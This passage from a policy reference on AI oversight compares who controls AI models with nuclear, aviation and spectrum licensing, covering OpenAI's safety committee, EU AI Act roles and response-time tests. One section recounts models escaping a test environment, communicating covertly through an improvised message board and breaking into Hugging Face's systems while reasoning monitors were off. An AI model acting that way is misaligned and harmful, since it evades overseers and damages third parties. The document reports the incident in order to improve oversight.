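For most of the first year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two new directors joined both boards in July 2026. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to appear on OpenAI's website.

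In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, as a director. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the committee and will observe the company's board without a vote. His appointment gives OpenAI the second separate director it had promised by late October.

Christiano seems a good choice for the role. He can judge technical evidence for himself, and he has said publicly that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But his appointment limits his work as an adviser to the US government's centre for testing AI models, where he will now stay out of all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

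Some directors sit on both of OpenAI's boards, much like the executives with dual roles at Vogtle. OpenAI's arrangement is an improvement because these directors should apply the same rule on both boards when the subject is safety, where the company's charter excludes shareholders' interests. But the same directors may spend the rest of the meeting on revenue and the planned public share sale, and would find it hard to forget what a delay would cost when voting on it.

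OpenAI requires directors who serve more than one organisation to take annual training in their duties to each. Training may help them recognise a conflict, but a simpler remedy would be to appoint more people like Kolter and Christiano.

The committee's dependence on the company for information may be a bigger problem. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may mean less than the campaigners think. Still, British nuclear inspectors would ask how the committee could tell a good safety report from a bad one if it relied on the report's writers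 to explain it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the events, mostly from reports by OpenAI and outside investigators.

- **12 May:** AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began communicating through an improvised message board. An OpenAI team noticed that month but did not understand its significance.
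- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to an evaluation of the models, but advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **4 July:** The agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its tests of their hacking ability three days later.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face reported that somebody had attacked it. Only afterwards did OpenAI realise that its own models were responsible.
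- **21 July:** OpenAI announced what had happened.

About 700 agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in the attack over a weekend, stealing credentials and copying private code. OpenAI had systems to monitor its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained access to other organisations' systems, though OpenAI's case was arguably the most serious.

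The power to halt releases did not help here, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees development, so it could probably have demanded a pause if it had known about the warnings of 27 June or 4 July. Nobody has disclosed whether it knew. It could hardly have learned of the attack itself in time, since OpenAI's own staff took about a week to notice.

Part-time directors can't fairly be expected to follow every test, but they could insist that staff tell them at once about certain events, such as a model getting out of its test environment, and stop the test until the committee agrees to resume it. Ships' crews have a similar route to top management through the designated person ashore.

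OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that staff use to decide whether a model is safe to develop and release, does not mention that the committee can halt a release. The policy dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. In August OpenAI promised to update it and also assigned the committee to oversee the investigation into the attack, which is a sensible use of the committee, although it comes after the harm.

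### A model that Microsoft already has

The committee's authority covers OpenAI Group and the affiliates it controls. Microsoft is a shareholder and partner, but OpenAI does not control it. It is also unclear from the published terms whether the committee reviews agreements with outside customers, and the campaigners have asked OpenAI to disclose whether the committee saw the Pentagon contract before OpenAI signed it.

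Suppose the committee halts a new model because testers have found that it helps people attack power stations. OpenAI's managers take it off the release schedule. Microsoft has access to the model under its licence, has spent months building a product on it, and thinks its own filters will solve the problem. If Microsoft's contract requires it to wait for the committee, the committee can still prevent the release. If the contract lets Microsoft decide for itself, the committee can only ask, as OpenAI reportedly did before the test in India.

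## Which of these tests work for software?

A regulator could settle a dispute like that if the law specified which company has the final say over a model. As of December 2026, the main AI laws do not specify this. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it gives different duties to the company that supplies an AI system and the company that uses it.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

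Under the AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes both definitions in its marked-up text of the law.

The Act treats a model and the systems built on it separately. Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on one of OpenAI's models, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to sort job applications. OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the supermarket is the deployer.

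A cloud company that runs somebody else's model does not clearly fit either role, because it does not sell the model as its own and its customers are the ones using it. It may count only as a distributor, with lighter duties, even if it is the only company that can read the logs and suspend a customer, as AWS can with Claude on Bedrock. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on who is responsible for what along the supply chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

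The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must have competent, trained people with real authority oversee these systems. If a deployer has reason to think a system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the regulator. Deployers must also keep the system logs they control for at least six months. These duties start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and in August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

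The duty to suspend is the Act's closest equivalent to a reactor operator's decision to shut down. Providers have a similar duty to correct, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's requirements. But if the provider and deployer disagree about whether a system is safe, neither duty establishes whose judgement prevails or who may switch the system back on.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an arrangement like the Pentagon's would fall outside it even in Europe.

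### When a firm that changes a model becomes its provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, another firm takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. If the firm only changes the name, a contract may allocate the duties differently.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, much as a shipowner hands the safety duty to a manager. It must give the new provider technical documents, warn it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. These obligations don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A firm that did so anyway would take on all the provider's duties with very little of the information needed to meet them. A British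 nuclear inspector would probably not accept a licensee in that position.

General-purpose models, such as Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, have a separate rule. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a firm that modifies one becomes a provider only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains.

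Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. A host would have to use more than 10²⁵ of its own to become a provider. If it used a thousandth of that to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, it would remove one of the developer's main safeguards but stay far below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding and the Commission judges each case separately, so it might still treat such a host as a provider. But the threshold measures how much computation a firm has used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to whether the firm has taken over the safety decisions.

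### Affiliates in the Act, the Code and SB 53

The European Commission's *Article 75* makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor, with some exceptions, when companies in the same corporate group develop both a model and the system built on it. The Office's authority also covers a deployer in that group. This prevents arguments between national regulators over a product like Grok, but it only settles which authority supervises the group. If executives held posts in several of the companies, as at Vogtle, an official would still need a way to tell which company's decisions they were making.

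Developers can sign the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and not to systems built on them. Commitment 8 requires a developer to allocate responsibility for overseeing and managing risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for checking it independently. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes this as covering who *at a provider* is responsible. A developer could therefore allocate every role properly even if a host made most of the daily decisions.

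California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies its strictest duties to developers of advanced models whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Counting affiliates' revenue keeps a group from avoiding those duties by putting its developer in a small company, the same problem the FCC faced with DISH's partners. But combined revenue does not show which affiliate makes the decisions.

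METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. This sample safety policy has useful sections on responsibilities, resources and independent outside assessors, but a developer could complete all of them without establishing whether a host can overrule it.

None of these rules tests who can make or reverse a safety decision. The Commission's November 2026 guidelines on labelling AI-generated content come a little closer to doing so. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) quotes them as making a firm a deployer if it is responsible for deciding to use a system and how to use it, which "does not necessarily require technical control". Like the American test of de facto control, this does not depend on who owns the equipment. But a firm can be responsible for a decision it has no technical means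 of reversing.

### Translating the nuclear list

The NRC's 22 areas are a better starting point because they name specific decisions. The table compares seven AI decisions with the nearest items on that list. The marks are judgements about whether someone makes much the same decision in both industries, and whether another company could overrule it in much the same way.

| AI decision | Nearest nuclear item | Match | Reason |
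|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a version | Starting up the plant | Partial | An operator can shut a reactor down again, but nobody can take back published weights |
| Suspending a model | Shutting down for repairs or closing permanently | Partial | A reactor is in one place, but several companies may be running copies of a model |
| Changing safeguards | Controlling the design and deciding whether a change needs approval | Partial | A host may control the filters while only the developer can change the original training |
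| Accepting a known fault | Judging whether safety equipment is operable and deferring repairs | Close | Somebody has to decide whether to keep going with the fault |
| Staffing the safety team | Staffing and employment terms for licensed staff, and changes to required posts | None | AI has no individually licensed operators and no posts fixed by a licence |
| Setting the budget | Setting budgets and spending money | Close | Whoever controls the money, or the computing power, can limit safety work |
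| Reporting incidents | Approving event reports and deciding whether to notify the NRC | Close | A company with the final say over reports can hide its own mistakes |

Even the tests that closely fit software need some adjustment. No document like a reactor's technical specifications sets a limit on how often a model may give a dangerous answer. A model that gives one in every 50,000 requests and handles 10 million requests a day gives 200 dangerous answers a day, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable. The nuclear test can show who makes that decision, but it provides no standard for making it.

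The staffing items have no equivalent for software because developers aren't required to keep particular safety posts filled. A regulator could create one by adding that requirement and then checking who can abolish the posts.

A list for AI would also need to include site security, because whoever guards the weights can prevent a theft that nobody could reverse. It would need the choice of training methods too, because training shapes how a model behaves and reactor operators have no comparable way to shape a reactor's behavior.

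### Where the comparison breaks down

A decision to stop a model has to reach every copy. A developer might correct a fault on its own service the same day while two cloud companies keep running the old version. The developer would then have final authority over one service and depend on contracts for the other two, so the answer to "who is in control?" would differ by service.

Copies that the public can download are even harder to recall. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Act defines recalling a system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. A developer could not do any of these things to weights it had published.

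Training also moves some safety decisions to a time when the host is not involved. A manager can overrule a reactor operator who refuses to restart, but a model's refusal results from choices the developer made months earlier, so there is no fresh decision for a manager to overrule. The host can still rewrite the instructions or ask the developer for a different version. Different companies can therefore control a model at different times, as happened with Claude at the Pentagon.

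AI systems change often, as CERRE points out, and a developer might replace a model several times in a year. A review as slow as the NRC's at Fort Calhoun could not keep up. A regulator would do better to approve the arrangement for making changes than to review each version, provided it found out when the arrangement changed.

### A condition about time

The FAA's rule for charter flights suits software better than the NRC's test does, because it requires the certificate holder to know about problems in time. The following condition extends that idea to any power to reverse a decision. It is this reference's own analysis, and not a legal test:

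**A power to reverse a decision counts as control only if noticing + deciding + acting takes less time than the harm.**

Both times start when the decision takes effect. The harm time ends when the harm becomes serious and the company can no longer prevent it by reversing the decision.

Suppose a host sends a developer one safety report a day, so the developer may take 24 hours to notice a problem. The developer's managers then need 6 hours to decide what to do, and the host needs 12 hours to restore the previous version. The problem may therefore last 42 hours.

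| Invented fault | Time until serious harm | Does the power to reverse count? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives wrong advice about a tax form due in three weeks | 504 hours | Yes, with 462 hours to spare |
| A gang gets the model to write attack software, piece by piece, over four days | 96 hours | Yes, with 54 hours to spare |
| An AI agent starts deleting customers' files | 20 minutes | No |

In the second case, the harm time ends when the gang gets the last piece it needs, not when it attacks somebody. Switching off the model once the gang has that piece would not take the software away.

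The developer should also use slow but realistic times, not averages. If nobody reads the reports at weekends, noticing could take 72 hours. The total would then rise to 90 hours, and the margin against the gang would shrink to 6 hours.

Faster managers would not solve the problem of the deleted files. An automatic limit might, if it detected mass deletion within a minute and stopped the agent a minute later, but it would sometimes interrupt customers who meant to delete many files. The alternative is to require the developer's approval before the agent goes into service. This veto is more useful when harm is fast, because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem afterwards. For slow harm, a right to reverse the decision later may be enough and causes less delay.

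OpenAI would have failed this condition in the attack on Hugging Face. It owned the models and was running the tests itself, but its staff didn't notice the attack until it was over.

Regulators are slower. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system the office supervises, the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. That may be reasonable for an investigation, but it means that a company, not a regulator, has to stop a fast-moving fault.

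The main difficulty is that nobody knows the harm time in advance, especially for a new model. A company would have to estimate it from tests and past incidents, and would have a reason to be optimistic. The total response time is still useful where harm builds up gradually. In the example of 200 dangerous answers a day, a 42-hour response would let through 350 and an 18-hour response 150. Both responses would come too late to prevent the harm, but the company can measure the benefit of responding faster.

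### One case under three tests

Imagine that a company called Calder Labs develops a model. Its sister company, Calder Online, sells access to the model and runs the service on computers belonging to Pinehurst Cloud, an outside partner.

Calder Labs must approve every new version. Its head of safety can reverse most of Calder Online's decisions, but if a version turns out to have a fault, Calder Online alone decides whether to keep it running for up to 30 days. Calder Labs' 50 safety researchers see only a weekly total of suspicious requests, because the logs are at Pinehurst. Calder Labs can inspect Calder Online and end its right to use the model at any time, but it has no contract with Pinehurst.

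The NRC would look for final authority, and Britain's ONR would look for enough knowledge to judge the work. The FCC, under its rule for leased spectrum, would look for a right to inspect the other company and end the arrangement. The table applies each test to Calder Labs.

| Decision | Final authority | Competence to judge | Right to inspect and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a version | Pass: no version goes live without its approval | Pass: its researchers have tested the version | Fail: it cannot check which version Pinehurst is running |
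| Loosening a filter | Pass: its head of safety can reverse the change | Fail: weekly totals do not show what the change has let through | Fail: the filter and its logs are at Pinehurst |
| Keeping a faulty version running | Fail: Calder Online has the final say for 30 days | Pass: its researchers understand the fault | Pass: it can inspect Calder Online and take the model away |

The three tests give different results for every decision because each detects a different weakness. A lawyer could find the 30-day clause by reading the agreement between the sister companies. The agreement wouldn't reveal the problem with the filter, because Calder Labs has all the rights it needs and lacks only the information to use them. The missing contract with Pinehurst matters most if Calder Online is slow or uncooperative.

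The last row also shows that ending an arrangement can be a drastic step. Calder Labs could stop the faulty version by taking the model away from every customer. It would hesitate to do this over a moderate fault, and the parent company, which would lose the revenue, could tell it not to. An inspector applying any of the three tests would miss that pressure unless they also looked at the parent.

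Suppose Calder Online loosens a filter on Friday evening because customers have complained about it. The weekly total reaches Calder Labs 144 hours later. Deciding takes 4 hours, and getting Pinehurst to restore the filter through Calder Online takes another 8. The filter is therefore back in place after 156 hours, by which time a gang that needs 96 hours would have finished. Calder Labs has final authority over the filter but fails the timing condition.

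The companies could fix this with fairly small changes. Pinehurst could send serious warnings straight to Calder Labs within an hour, with enough detail to investigate, and restore a filter within 2 hours if Calder Labs asked. This would cut the total to 7 hours. Calder Labs would also need a right to inspect the filter and its logs, but the group would not have to move staff or reorganise.

### How could anyone check?

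A regulator could begin with the contracts and with records of disagreements, as at Vogtle. With software, an assessor could also test control more directly by planting a harmless fault in a test account, without warning, and timing how long the companies took to notice it and restore the earlier version. If four such drills took 5, 7, 9 and 40 hours, the assessor should ask about the 40-hour one rather than take reassurance from the average of about 15. These drills would show if a company had a right that nobody could use in time, but not whether managers would stop a profitable product.

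The AI Office's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that some concerned security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. A developer that supplies misleading information risks a fine. The office could use the same power to ask for response times and for examples of a developer overruling a host.

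Some developers now let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

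OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These evaluators could learn things that an outsider reading contracts would miss, such as whether managers overrule the safety team or release a model before testing is finished. The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right, because a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR can only report what it finds. A developer that invites evaluators in could presumably also decline to renew the arrangement. A delay in publishing the report may also matter if people are already using the model.

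Evaluators at a developer may also have trouble seeing what happens at the companies that host its system. If Anthropic cannot read the logs of Claude on Bedrock, an evaluator at Anthropic cannot get them from Anthropic either. Checking Calder Labs would similarly require access to Pinehurst. An evaluator at the developer could still find out how much the developer knows about its hosts, which would be enough to show that Calder Labs was relying on weekly totals.

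### The case against borrowing from licensing

Licensing is expensive, and a strict test of control can prevent useful arrangements. The FCC called its old approach "overly circumscribed and restrictive" when it relaxed the test for leased spectrum in *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003). It estimated that the paperwork under the new rules would still take about 71,000 filers 641,000 hours and cost $117 million a year. A cloud company with models from thirty developers might face thirty sets of approvals and inspections, and the cost would be hardest on the smallest developers.

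This is a good argument against requiring consent for every hosting agreement. It is a weaker argument against a duty to measure response times for the few decisions that could cause severe harm, because a competent developer would want to know those times anyway. Some harm from AI, unlike radio interference, would also continue after somebody switched off the source.

A more serious objection is that a duty to keep control could give a few developers too much power. If the law required them to keep final control over every copy, they could switch off software that hospitals, banks and governments depend on. Such a law would also effectively ban publishing weights, since a developer that publishes them cannot keep control. That would remove the copies that outside researchers examine and that customers can run without anyone's permission.

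Nuclear regulation gives the final say over a reactor to the licensee that operates it, not to the company that designed it. Applying the same rules to AI would give final authority over a system to the customer or the host, and the developer's role would be closer to that of ONR's "Responsible Designer". This would limit developers' power, but some customers would lack the expertise to use their authority well. A large bank might be able to hire enough people to question a developer's safety report, but a dental practice could not.

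Customers also have a claim to some of these decisions, because they know what would happen if the system stopped. The AI Act already requires deployers to suspend a dangerous high-risk system and lets them organise their own oversight. Suppose an ambulance service uses a model to help assign vehicles, and the developer discovers a fault that might delay one ambulance a week. Switching the model off immediately on a busy night could delay thirty ambulances. The developer would have no way of knowing that, so the ambulance service could reasonably insist on keeping the model running until its dispatchers were ready to work without it.
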